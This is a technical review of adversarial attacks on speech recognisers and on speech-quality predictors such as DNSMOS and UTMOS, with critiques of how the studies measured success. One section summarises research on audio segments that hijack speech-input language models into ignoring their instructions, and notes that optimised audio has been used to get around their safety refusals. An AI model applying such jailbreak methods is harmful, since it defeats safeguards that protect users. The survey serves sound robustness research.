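These success rates cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the definition of success ranges from any wrong word to a chosen phrase. Figures for the same attack also vary with what is counted. Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of about 50% for Devil's Whisper. This differs from the figure Chen and colleagues report, apparently because Zheng and colleagues count individual recordings and Chen and colleagues count commands.

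The query counts are no more reliable. Zheng and colleagues report about 300,000 queries for Taori and colleagues' attack, which would fit 3,000 rounds of 100 candidates each, but Yu and colleagues ran the same attack and report an average of 9,620. Yu and colleagues' count for their own method may be too low. They report 0.41 seconds per round and 474 seconds per example, which works out to 1,156 rounds per example, almost exactly the number of queries they report. But their published algorithm scores a whole population of candidates in each round, and each candidate should need its own query.

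### Why targeted examples seldom transfer

Attackers would not need queries if examples transferred between recognisers, but the survey *SoK* found that targeted examples rarely worked even on another copy of the same recogniser. This is partly because a sentence requires many correct decisions in a row, whereas an image classifier makes only one. If an example made for one recogniser had a 95% chance of producing the right symbol in any given frame of another, and the frames were independent, the chance of getting 50 frames right would be under 8%.

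Some of the same researchers later studied why transfer is limited in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022). They changed one stage of the recogniser at a time, measured the effect on transfer, and identified six factors: the type of input, the MFCC step, recurrent layers, the type of output, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the output sequence. Several of these are specific to speech recognition, which helps explain why targeted examples transfer more easily between image models.

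Attacks that only make a recogniser fail transfer to other recognisers more easily than attacks that make it output a chosen sentence. Tay and colleagues made examples for DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method and tested them on four other recognisers. Sphinx's word error rate rose from 35% to 85% and Kaldi's from 32% to 49%, while the human error rate rose from 7% to 10%. DeepSpeech itself still got about half the words right, so the attack may not have been working properly.

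Abdullah and colleagues' deletion attack should transfer too, especially from a robust recogniser to a weaker one. They estimate that between 42% and 87% of the clips made for Google's phone model would also fool each of the other recognisers, while only 3% of those made for DeepSpeech would fool the phone model. They did not test this directly, but counted a clip as transferable if its distortion was at least the average needed to fool the other recogniser.

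Chen and colleagues found that a targeted attack can sometimes transfer if it is loud enough. Their examples for Kaldi worked for all ten commands on Google's model for phone calls but for none on Google's model for voice commands, so models from the same company evidently don't always have similar weaknesses.

Newer recognisers may be more exposed to transferred attacks. Like UTMOS and SCOREQ, many of them build on wav2vec 2.0 or a similar network trained on unlabelled speech, an approach called self-supervised learning. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found that targeted examples transferred between such recognisers with up to 80% accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. At that ratio, the perturbation has a thousandth of the speech's energy, far less than in Devil's Whisper. They also varied the training and found that self-supervised learning was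 the main cause of the transfer. Poor transfer is therefore a property of particular recognisers, and a system's owner cannot rely on it for protection.

### One signal for many recordings

Most perturbations fit a single recording, so the attacker has to know in advance what the victim will say. A universal perturbation is one signal that works on many recordings, including ones the attacker has never heard. To find it, the attacker adds the same δ to every clip in a training set and adjusts it to raise the average loss:

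maximise average over x of Loss(f(x + δ), correct transcript of x), subject to D(δ) < ε

The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) notes that universal adversarial perturbations were already known to work on images and describes an untargeted one for DeepSpeech. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues used DeepSpeech's gradients to build a perturbation and found that it also disrupted a recogniser with a different architecture.

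The attacker runs the slow search for a universal signal only once and can then add the signal to live speech. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage over their own method, which needs about eight minutes for each example. Making the recogniser output a chosen sentence is harder with a universal signal, since the same δ has to override different words each time.

### Whisper and speech-input language models

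OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio and handles accents and background noise well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that it was still vulnerable to optimised perturbations. With access to its gradients, they could greatly increase its errors or make it output a chosen sentence, using perturbations 35 to 45 dB weaker than the speech. They could also make Whisper misidentify the language, which often made the transcript useless.

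Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end marker. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) exploits this with a universal segment of sound that the attacker plays before the speech. The segment was optimised on many recordings to make the end marker the most probable first token, so that the transcript would be empty. This is much easier than building a universal attack that forces Whisper to output a chosen sentence, because the attacker has to influence only one token, whatever the speaker says.

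A 0.64-second audio segment stopped the Whisper model it was made for from transcribing more than 97% of recordings, and it often worked on other collections of speech. Computing the segment required the model's parameters, but OpenAI has published them. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used a similar segment to make Whisper translate speech into English when it was set to transcribe.

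Speech-input language models connect a speech network to a large language model, so they can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. Adding a fixed audio segment before the speech could make the models return nothing or perform a different task from the one in the written instructions. The researchers also made segments designed to affect only certain inputs, such as speech in a particular language or by speakers of one gender. A developer who tested such a segment only on other recordings could conclude that it was harmless. Other researchers have used optimised audio to get speech-input models to answer requests that their safety training should make them refuse.

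## Driving a quality score to a chosen value

The attacks on recognisers and speech-input models targeted words or what a system does with them, whereas Lin and colleagues targeted the scores from DNSMOS P.835, Microsoft's quality predictor. It scores a recording separately for speech, background noise and overall quality. The researchers asked whether a perturbation that people cannot hear could move all three scores to values chosen in advance. They presented the work at ICASSP, a large signal-processing conference, in June 2023.

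### The objective

Let f(x) be the three scores that DNSMOS gives to a recording x, and let y be the three scores that the attacker wants. The attack solves

minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₁ + c · ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₁, subject to relative peak level of δ < −30 dB

F is the short-time spectrum, and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. The spectral term measures how much the sound has changed. The target term adds up the distance between each of the three scores and its target, and Lin and colleagues multiply it by c = 10.

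Suppose DNSMOS gives a recording scores of 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73, and the attacker wants 1 for all three. The distances are 3.06, 3.16 and 2.73, so with a weight of 10 the target term starts at 89.5. Moving one score 0.1 closer to its target lowers this term by 1, so the search accepts a change to the sound that does this if it raises the spectral term by less than 1. The decrease for each 0.1 step stays the same until the score reaches its target, whereas with squared differences it would shrink as the score got closer.

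The spectral term uses frames of 512 samples, with a new frame every 128 samples and 257 frequencies per frame, so a nine-second clip has about 289,000 values. The short-time spectrum of a sum is the sum of the spectra, so F(x + δ) − F(x) equals F(δ), which does not depend on the recording x. As written, the term therefore penalizes a faint tone in a pause as much as the same tone under a loud vowel. It does not use the masking thresholds that Qin and colleagues built into their attack on Lingvo three years earlier.

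The paper writes the spectral term as a sum, but the program probably takes an average. With a sum, an average change of 0.001 per value would add 289 to the total, over three times what the attack could gain by reaching all its targets in the example above. The best solution would then be to leave the recording almost unchanged. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to find out which one the program uses, because c = 10 gives the target term far more influence with an average than with a sum.

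To enforce the limit on δ, Lin and colleagues scale each recording and write the perturbation as

δ = 0.03 · tanh(z)

Because tanh never exceeds 1, the relative peak level for a recording with a peak of 1 stays below

20 · log₁₀(0.03) ≈ −30.5 dB

The search adjusts z instead of δ, so it never has to cut δ back. The paper does not give the number of rounds.

### Comparison with the attack on DeepSpeech

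The limit uses the decibel measure from Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech. Most other differences arise because DNSMOS outputs numbers.

| | Carlini and Wagner | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | A transcript | Three scores |
| Distance from the target | CTC loss | Sum of three absolute differences |
| Decoding | Greedy or beam search | None |
| Limit on relative peak level | Lowered after each success | Fixed at about −30.5 dB |
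| Criterion for success | Exact match with the target sentence | No stated tolerance |
| Result | 100% success, mean level −31 dB | Individual examples |

Carlini and Wagner needed CTC loss because a transcript changes in steps of at least one character. A quality score changes smoothly with the audio, so the attacker can use gradient descent to reduce the difference between the score and the target. The attack involves no choice of alignment and no decoder that might produce a different result.

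An attack on a quality score can also partly succeed. If an attacker tries to lower a score from 4 to 1 but only gets it down to 2, the score is still wrong by two points, whereas a transcript with one wrong word may be useless to an attacker who wanted a particular command.

### Reversing the scores

Lin and colleagues set the target for each score as far from the original as possible. The target is 5 if the original score is 3 or lower, and 1 if it is above 3. A recording with scores of 3.1, 2.8 and 3.2 would therefore have targets of 1, 5 and 1.

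These targets are at the ends of the scale, where DNSMOS had little training data for its speech and overall scores. Reddy and colleagues report that most of these training ratings were between 3 and 4, with few near 1 or 5. Most background ratings were above 4.

The paper details one example, a clip from the DNS-2020 collection of noisy speech. The attack lowered the clip's DNSMOS scores from 4.06 to 0.99 for speech, from 4.16 to 1.0 for background and from 3.73 to 1.0 overall. The perturbation had a relative peak level of −36 dB, or 1.6% of the recording's peak, about half of what the limit allows. Lin and colleagues say the perturbation is concealed within the spoken parts of the clip. The spectral term, as written, does not favour those parts, so this pattern probably depends on where DNSMOS is most sensitive.

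On their demonstration page, Lin and colleagues give the scores for this clip and eight others, in the order speech, background, overall:

| Clip | Before | After | Target under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS-2020, 1 | 4.17, 4.49, 3.98 | 1.14, 1.22, 0.97 | 1, 1, 1 |
| DNS-2020, 2 | 4.06, 4.16, 3.73 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | 1, 1, 1 |
| DNS-2020, 3 | 2.37, 2.50, 1.83 | 4.89, 4.97, 4.69 | 5, 5, 5 |
| TIMIT, 1 | 1.06, 1.05, 1.00 | 5.00, 4.24, 4.35 | 5, 5, 5 |
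| TIMIT, 2 | 3.85, 1.82, 2.22 | 4.06, 5.00, 4.17 | 1, 5, 5 |
| TIMIT, 3 | 4.05, 3.07, 3.21 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1, 1, 1 |
| VCTK-DEMAND, 1 | 1.03, 1.05, 0.98 | 4.01, 3.27, 3.23 | 5, 5, 5 |
| VCTK-DEMAND, 2 | 1.38, 1.09, 1.09 | 4.28, 4.00, 3.70 | 5, 5, 5 |
| VCTK-DEMAND, 3 | 2.33, 1.40, 1.54 | 4.00, 4.00, 3.72 | 5, 5, 5 |

The attack works in both directions. It raises the overall score of the third DNS-2020 clip from 1.83, below "poor", to 4.69, close to "excellent". Real speech seldom scores that high. Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack on their own competition entry and note in *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* that clean recordings from the VCTK collection get DNSMOS scores of only about 3.2. All three clips in the table from VCTK-DEMAND, which mixes VCTK speech with noise, began with overall scores below 1.6, and after the attack they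 scored at least as well as typical clean recordings.

In these examples, the attack was more accurate when it lowered scores. Every score in the three lowered clips ended within 0.22 of its target, but several of the raised scores stopped well short of 5. For the second TIMIT clip, the rule set targets of 1 for the speech score and 5 for the overall score, which would be a strange combination for a listener to give. The speech score rose slightly instead of falling. Four of the nine scores for the VCTK-DEMAND clips ended between 4.00 and 4.01. This suggests that Lin and colleagues used a target of 4 for those clips, although the paper describes only the rule above.

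### The missing success rate

The paper does not report how often the attack reached its targets. It treats the network as attacked whenever the target differs from the original score, without defining how close the new score must be to the target. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) points out that Lin and colleagues count any change in the prediction as an attack, while later studies use other criteria, so the results are not comparable.

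The number of clips that count as successes depends heavily on the criterion. If all three scores had to end within 0.5 of the rule's targets, four of the nine demonstration clips would pass. If the overall score only had to move by at least one point, all nine would pass, since the smallest change was 1.95. Neither figure estimates the general success rate, because Lin and colleagues chose which clips to display.

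To retrain DNSMOS to resist the attack, they made a perturbation for each of the 11,572 training clips and 824 test clips in VCTK-DEMAND. They plot the average change in the test clips' scores, but this does not show what share of the clips reached their targets. The evidence shows that very large errors are possible in both directions, but not how many recordings would resist the attack.

### The listening test

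A change in the score is a mistake only if the speech still sounds about the same. Keeping the peak level of the added noise low does not guarantee this. When Huang and Toda added random noise with an amplitude of 0.01 to clean speech, the MOS fell from 4.46 to 2.01, so a large drop in the predicted score would have been correct.

Lin and colleagues therefore played 30 pairs of recordings to 35 people, with ten pairs drawn at random from each of the three collections. From each collection, seven pairs contained an original and its altered version, and three contained the same unaltered clip twice, for a total of 21 altered pairs and 9 identical ones. Participants said whether the recordings in each pair were identical or different, and could replay them as often as they liked.

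For each pair, at least 25 of the 35 people (71%) called it identical. Two pairs had the most reports of a difference, with 10 each, and one of those pairs was in fact identical.

Lin and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 questions each participant answered correctly. The scores ranged from 8 to 17. They compared each score with the 15 that someone would average by tossing a coin for every answer:

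z = 2 · (correct answers − 15) / √30

By the paper's approximation, a person guessing at random would get at least 17 answers right about 23% of the time (z = 0.73). Since nobody scored higher than 17, Lin and colleagues concluded that very likely none of the participants could tell altered pairs from identical ones.

### Why a low score does not prove guessing

The calculation assumes that a person who cannot hear the perturbation will answer "identical" and "different" equally often, but most participants called every pair identical. If all 35 had guessed at random, the chance that nobody scored above 17 would have been only about one in a thousand.

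A participant's score is the number of pairs they correctly called different or identical. The test had more than twice as many altered pairs as identical ones, so the score depends heavily on how willing the participant was to report a difference. The table applies the paper's formula to four imaginary listeners.

| Listener | Altered pairs called different, of 21 | Identical pairs called different, of 9 | Correct answers | Chance of doing at least as well by tossing a coin |
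|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "identical" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 99% |
| Hears 8 altered pairs, no false alarms | 8 | 0 | 17 | 23% |
| Reports many differences, often wrongly | 12 | 4 | 17 | 23% |
| Always answers "different" | 21 | 9 | 21 | 1% |

The second listener hears more than a third of the perturbations and never reports a difference that isn't there, but the paper's test counts this as guessing. If someone called 8 of the 30 pairs different at random, there would be only a 3.5% chance that all 8 were altered. The last listener could pass the test as able to hear the perturbation without hearing any of the audio.

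Perception researchers call this problem response bias. *Visual processing*, a study of visual awareness, notes that people reluctant to report a faint stimulus get fewer answers right than people willing to guess. The usual remedy is to count hits (real differences that the listener reports) separately from false alarms (reports of a difference between identical recordings).

*Near-Merger and Contextual Sensitivity in the Perception of /n-l/ in Sichuan Mandarin* (2026) applies this remedy to a similar test with pairs of speech sounds. For one vowel, listeners reported a difference in 36.5% of the pairs that differed and in 22% of those that did not. They could hear some of the differences but were strongly inclined to answer "same". A listener with the same rates in Lin and colleagues' test would average 14.7 correct answers out of 30, slightly below the 15 expected from random guessing.

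The individual scores are therefore weak evidence that the perturbations were inaudible. One participant scored 17, but we can't tell from the total whether that person resembled the second listener in the table or the third. Even 8 hits with no false alarms could be luck, because there were 35 participants.

### Comparing altered and identical pairs

The counts for each pair are better evidence because they do not depend on the assumption about coin tossing. A general reluctance to report differences would affect altered and identical pairs alike, so if the perturbations were easy to hear, participants should have reported differences in the altered pairs much more often than in the identical pairs. No more than 29% of participants reported a difference in any altered pair, and an identical pair tied for the most reports. Some of the reports for altered pairs were therefore probably false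 alarms.

The perturbations do not have to be completely inaudible to show that DNSMOS makes large errors. Even if a few participants heard a difference, one that most people miss after unlimited replays could hardly justify lowering a recording from "good" to "bad".

However, a tie for the highest count does not rule out a difference between the average hit and false-alarm rates. Lin and colleagues show how many pairs received each number of reports, but they do not separate altered pairs from identical ones.

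Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* that the lack of a significant difference is not enough to show that there is no effect, because a test can miss a real effect if it has too few listeners or measures the wrong thing. In their own listening test on a related attack, they used equivalence tests to calculate how large an effect the data could rule out.

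Lin and colleagues' data would allow a similar calculation, given the separate rates at which participants reported a difference for altered and identical pairs. The 35 participants gave 735 answers about altered pairs and 315 about identical ones. If they reported a difference in about 15% of each, the gap between the two rates would have a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are not independent. This would set a fairly strict limit on how often people heard the perturbations.

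The result may also depend on the recordings. Of the 30 pairs, 20 came from DNS-2020 and VCTK-DEMAND, which mix speech with background noise that can mask a faint perturbation. A perturbation that raises a noisy clip's score should be easier to hide than one that lowers a clean clip's score. The paper does not report the listening results separately for raised and lowered scores.

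## How the problem changes when the target is a quality score

Lin and colleagues needed a listening test to show that DNSMOS was wrong. Carlini and Wagner ran no such test for DeepSpeech, and their main result does not depend on one. A recogniser that transcribes one sentence as another is wrong even when the recording is full of hiss, because hiss does not change what the speaker said.

Hiss makes a recording sound worse. In the SMACK listening test, clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method had a MOS of 1.89, compared with 3.77 for the originals. A recogniser that returned the attacker's sentence for those clips was wrong, but a quality predictor that scored them nearly two points lower than the originals would have been right.

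The same difference exists for images, as *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains. Adding visible noise to a photograph of a dog lowers its quality, but the photograph still shows a dog. To show that a quality model is wrong, an attacker has to keep the noise too faint for people to notice, or measure how much it lowers the true quality.

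### What a little noise does to speech

Huang and Toda used random noise with an amplitude of 0.01 as a baseline for their attacks on UTMOS. The noise lowered listeners' MOS from 4.46 to 2.01.

The paper does not give the speech level. If 0.01 is the average (root-mean-square) amplitude of the noise and the speech averages 0.07, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 17 dB. Devil's Whisper hid commands in songs at 8 to 12 dB, so an attack on a recogniser can succeed even when the perturbation is louder, relative to the original audio, than this noise.

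The UTMOS score for the noisy clips fell from 4.30 to 2.51. Counting every large score change as a successful attack would include this drop, even though the score should have fallen further.

### The two targets side by side

| | Recogniser | Quality predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A sequence of words | One or more numbers, usually from 1 to 5 |
| What listeners must agree on | The words are the same as before | The recording sounds as good as before, or has become worse while the score has not |
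| Direction of error | None; a wrong transcript is simply wrong | Too high or too low |
| Size of error that matters | One word can be enough | A few tenths of a point, or less in a close ranking |
| Test of success | Compare the transcript with the target sentence | Compare the change in the score with the change in listeners' ratings |
| Likely attacker | An outsider who wants to control a device or prevent transcription | A developer or contestant who wants a better score |
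| Transmission channel | Often a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone | Usually a file that the predictor reads directly |

*IOI*, a paper on attacking image- and video-quality metrics, counts both raising and lowering a quality score as attacks, but describes raising it as more useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues found it easier to raise the scores of poor images and to lower the scores of good ones.

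There is no natural threshold for the size of the error. Alavi and Williamson require a rise of more than 0.3 points. That is smaller than the typical error on a single clip, which was about 0.48 points for one of the predictors they trained (a mean squared error of 0.234). But random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of clips, while an attack that raises every clip's score by 0.3 raises the average by 0.3. Much smaller shifts can matter in a contest. Ochiai and colleagues describe how the organisers of URGENT 2026, a competition for software that cleans up speech, round each system's average to two decimals before ranking, so a difference of 0.01 can change a system's rank on that metric.

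The likely attackers are insiders who already have the predictor and control the file it scores. According to *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026), the organisers of another contest replaced their official quality metric after some entries received implausibly high DNSMOS scores. Klement and colleagues, who entered that contest, showed that they could push DNSMOS to extreme values without making the words harder for a recogniser to transcribe. Training a system to get high predicted scores can exploit the same weaknesses unintentionally.

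These attackers upload a file, so they avoid the problems of playback, but the function they optimize may still differ slightly from the one that scores the file. Ochiai and colleagues had to replace some of the predictors' processing steps, such as resampling, to compute gradients, but the scores from the original predictors still rose.

### Maximum differentiation competition

In an attack on a quality score, the attacker tries to change either the model's score or the quality that people perceive while keeping the other fixed. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) developed this idea in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* as a way to compare two models of the same perceptual quantity.

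The usual comparison collects people's ratings for many images and checks which model predicts them better. But there are so many possible images that even a collection of thousands covers almost none of them. Wang and Simoncelli instead search for the images on which the models disagree most:

1. Start with a distorted image and hold the first model's score fixed.
2. Change the image to make the second model's score as high as possible, then make another version with the lowest possible score.
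3. Ask people which of the two versions is better.
4. Swap the models and repeat.

If people can easily tell which version is better, the model with the fixed score is wrong, because it rates the two versions as equal.

Their simplest example is the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model measures the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. For a square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 90, the first model gives a contrast of 10 in both cases, while the second gives 1 and 0.11. If people see much stronger contrast in the first picture, the first model is wrong.

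For photographs, each step of the search takes the gradient of the second model's score, removes the part that would change the first model's score, and moves the image in the remaining direction. It then corrects any drift in the first score.

Wang and Simoncelli used this method to compare mean squared error with SSIM, a metric that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images. They did no better than chance when there was little distortion, but with more distortion they could distinguish images with the same mean squared error much more reliably than images with the same SSIM. SSIM was therefore the better model.

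The test can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right. A gradient search can stop before it reaches the most extreme image, so Wang and Simoncelli warn that failing to find a visible difference may not be evidence that the model is right.

### Two attacks on UTMOS

Huang and Toda's attacks have the same structure, although their formulation comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. Let f(x) be the score UTMOS gives a recording x, q(x) the MOS listeners would give it, and x₀ the original recording.

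A score-preserving attack makes speech sound worse while the predicted score stays high:

minimise −|q(x) − q(x₀)| + λ · |f(x) − f(x₀)|

A quality-preserving attack lowers the predicted score while the speech sounds the same:

minimise −|f(x) − f(x₀)| + λ · |q(x) − q(x₀)|

In both objectives, the first term rewards a change in one quantity and the second penalises a change in the other. If λ is too large, the search hardly moves from its starting point. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect and both quantities fall together.

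In a score-preserving attack, the attacker tries to make a large change to the audio while keeping the score the same. Most attacks on recognisers don't seek a large perturbation, though the hidden voice commands of 2015 and 2016 did.

A program cannot collect listener ratings at every step, so Huang and Toda replaced the change in q with the Euclidean distance between x and x₀. This distance is a crude substitute because flipping the sign of every sample in a recording produces a large distance but no audible change, while clearly audible noise can produce a small one.

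Because small changes to a waveform are so easy to hear, Huang and Toda searched in three different spaces:

- In the waveform space, the attack changes the samples directly.
- In the mel spectrogram space, it changes the energy in each mel band. HiFi-GAN, a neural vocoder, then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. HiFi-GAN learned from clean speech, so its output should resemble clean speech even when the spectrogram is unusual.
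- In the latent space of EnCodec, a neural audio codec, it changes the numbers that the codec uses to represent a recording in compressed form. EnCodec's decoder turns these into a waveform. EnCodec learned from music and noise as well as speech, so it should restrict the output less than HiFi-GAN does.

In the last two spaces, UTMOS scores the decoded waveform, and the program backpropagates through the decoder. Many speech synthesisers use HiFi-GAN or EnCodec to produce their output, so a weakness an attacker can reach through either decoder could also affect a synthesiser trained to raise its UTMOS score.

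Huang and Toda chose 30 speakers at random from LibriSpeech and took one clean recording from each. The recordings lasted three to five seconds and had UTMOS scores between 4 and 5. Each attack ran for 50 steps with the Adam optimiser.

### Bad speech with a good score

In all three spaces, the score-preserving attack produced recordings with much lower PESQ scores than the originals but UTMOS scores close to the target. Random noise had lowered both scores, so UTMOS does respond to ordinary degradation. The attack works by finding specific distortions that UTMOS misses.

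During the searches in the mel spectrogram and EnCodec spaces, PESQ fell gradually while UTMOS stayed high. In the waveform space, the first step filled the recording with white noise, and both scores dropped sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise until the UTMOS score was high again, but PESQ remained low.

Huang and Toda hypothesize that the two decoders keep the output close to speech, while nothing restricts the waveform. The step size may be a simpler explanation. Adam's first step usually changes every value by about the learning rate, which was 0.01 for the waveform, so one step could add noise about as strong as the random noise that listeners had rated 2.01.

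Huang and Toda did not play the score-preserving samples to the listening panel, because PESQ and their own listening had already indicated severe damage. This was reasonable, and the result convincingly shows that UTMOS can overrate bad speech. But without a MOS for these samples, we do not know how bad speech can sound to listeners and still get a UTMOS score above 4.

Alavi and Williamson point out another limit, which is that the attack only tries to maintain the original recording's UTMOS score, whereas training a speech generator on UTMOS rewards any increase in the score. Huang and Toda left for future work attacks that start from poor recordings, where the score has more room to rise.

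### Good speech with a bad score

The quality-preserving attack was much harder. Huang and Toda measured its success as PESQ minus UTMOS. A perfect attack would keep PESQ at 4.5 and lower UTMOS to 1.0, for a difference of 3.5. The best settings on the 30 recordings gave these averages:

| Search space | PESQ | UTMOS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 2.20 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Mel spectrogram with HiFi-GAN | 2.26 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
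| EnCodec latent | 3.12 | 1.32 | 1.80 |

Fourteen people then rated ten samples from each of eight conditions on the usual five-point scale. The last column below is the listeners' MOS minus the UTMOS score, so a positive number means UTMOS underrated the speech.

| Condition | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners' MOS | MOS minus UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 | 0.16 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 | −0.50 |
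| Waveform, λ = 10⁷ | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 | 0.49 |
| Waveform, λ = 10⁶ | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 | 1.19 |
| HiFi-GAN, λ = 10⁵ | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.24 | 0.08 |
| HiFi-GAN, λ = 10⁴ | 1.35 | 2.19 | 1.96 | 0.61 |
| EnCodec, λ = 10⁶ | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| EnCodec, λ = 10⁵ | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 | 1.75 |

Listeners rated every attacked condition at least 0.85 points below the originals, and all the differences were statistically significant.

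Some of the attacks still caused large errors in UTMOS. In the last condition, listeners rated the speech "fair", but UTMOS scored it close to "bad". The predicted score fell by 2.94 points and the listeners' rating by 1.35, so the decline that listeners heard accounted for less than half of the fall in the predicted score. With HiFi-GAN and λ = 10⁵, by contrast, the UTMOS score matched the listeners' rating almost exactly, so the attack had only damaged the speech.

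The decoders may have caused some of that damage. HiFi-GAN and EnCodec alter a recording slightly even when the attacker changes nothing, and the listening test included no clips that had only been through the decoders. In Alavi and Williamson's experiments, EnCodec alone lowered UTMOS by an average of 0.07, so it probably explains little of the fall in the predicted score, though it could explain more of the fall in listeners' ratings.

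Huang and Toda conclude that fully quality-preserving attacks on UTMOS were not achievable, but their data show only that they did not find one with 50 steps in these three spaces. In maximum differentiation terms, the attack was meant to change the UTMOS score while keeping the distance from the original small. When listeners heard the difference, that was evidence against distance as a measure of quality, and it revealed little about whether UTMOS was robust.

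### PESQ as a stand-in for listeners

Huang and Toda used PESQ to choose settings and samples because they could not run a listening test for every attack. They avoided DNSMOS and NISQA because these might have adversarial weaknesses of their own. PESQ also has an advantage over any quality predictor here because it can compare the altered recording with the clean original.

PESQ scores correlated closely with the listeners' ratings in this test, at 0.90 for single samples and 0.96 for the averages of the eight conditions. The second figure hardly changes when the originals and the random noise are left out, so it does not depend only on those two extremes.

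PESQ scores and listener ratings still disagreed in some cases. PESQ gave the random noise 1.32 and the harsher HiFi-GAN attack 2.19, although listeners rated them about equally, at 2.01 and 1.96. PESQ may therefore exaggerate the harm from noise relative to the harm from a vocoder. The correlation also comes from a test without any score-preserving samples, so it is only indirect evidence that PESQ scored those samples correctly.

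PESQ was useful partly because the search never optimised it. A speech enhancer trained to maximise PESQ can produce audio that scores very well but sounds bad to listeners, so PESQ would be a poor measure of audio quality for an attack that targeted it.

### Comparison with the attack on DNSMOS

Lin and colleagues reported that most people did not notice perturbations that drastically changed DNSMOS scores. Huang and Toda's listeners heard every attack that lowered UTMOS. The studies seem to conflict, but they have little in common beyond the general method:

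| | Lin and colleagues | Huang and Toda |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | DNSMOS, which reads a spectrum | UTMOS, which reads the waveform |
| Recordings | Noisy and clean | Clean |
| Limit on the perturbation | 3% of the recording's peak | None, only a penalty on distance |
| Search | Optimiser and number of steps not stated | Adam, 50 steps |
| Listening test | 35 people judged whether pairs were identical | 14 people graded each clip |

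Huang and Toda's perturbations must have been considerably more audible, because the listening tests alone cannot explain the difference. People usually notice small changes more easily when they compare two versions than when they grade one clip at a time, so Huang and Toda's test should have been easier for an attack to pass.

The search settings may be part of the reason. Carlini and Wagner's search ran for up to 5,000 rounds, while Huang and Toda's waveform attack could start by adding obvious noise and then had 49 steps to remove it. When the penalty was strong enough to improve the sound again, the UTMOS score rose too.

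UTMOS may also be harder to fool than DNSMOS, but a related result suggests that a better search would fool it. Alavi and Williamson attacked a predictor that, like UTMOS, builds on wav2vec 2.0 and was trained on the same collection of rated synthetic speech. Using the predictor's gradients, they took 50 steps and changed no sample by more than 0.002. This raised the score by over 0.3 points on 99.9% of recordings. They ran no listening test, and they raised scores whereas Huang and Toda lowered them, so the result does not prove that a quality-preserving attack on UTMOS exists. But it shows that a perturbation with a fifth of the amplitude of Huang and Toda's first step can change a similar model's score.

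Neither study refutes the other. To find out whether DNSMOS is easier to attack than UTMOS, researchers would have to attack both using the same recordings, perturbation limit and search method, then play the results to the same listeners.

### Attacks on image-quality models

Researchers have studied attacks on image-quality models more extensively, and several of these attacks build on maximum differentiation. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, first tried raising a metric's score while limiting the mean squared error. This was too slow for video, so they trained one fixed pattern to add to any frame. On one metric, the pattern achieved about 70% of the first method's increase in 0.1% of the time. Four of the seven metrics tested were vulnerable to such patterns. Antsiferova, Abud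 and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the robustness of modern no-reference image- and video-quality metrics*, extended the comparison to 15 metrics and several kinds of attack.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an optimised attack on models that predict quality scores. In a preliminary experiment in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024), random noise made a classifier mislabel 92.6% of images but changed quality scores by an average of only 2.09 points out of 100.

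Zhang and colleagues dealt with the problem of true quality by using human judgments in the attack. For each image, they made altered versions with different values of λ, ranging from obvious distortion to almost none. People compared each version with the original and said whether the two looked identical. The researchers kept the versions that people failed to distinguish at least 75% of the time, then chose the one with the largest change in predicted quality. They found such images for all four models they tested, but an image that fooled one model did not fool the others.

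## Raising scores in speech enhancement competitions

Developers of speech enhancement software, which removes noise, echo and other damage from recordings, regularly compare their systems in contests. Organisers often score the entries with quality predictors, so contestants have a motive to attack the predictors.

In one such contest, the REAL-TSE Challenge (2026), teams downloaded the test recordings, processed them with their own systems and uploaded the resulting audio files. One of its two tracks had no limit on computing time. One of the four scores in the ranking came from DNSMOS, whose parameters are public, so a contestant could use them to adjust each file before uploading it. The adjustments would not have to survive playback. The rules banned using the test recordings to optimise a model, but a contestant can edit an output file without changing the model.

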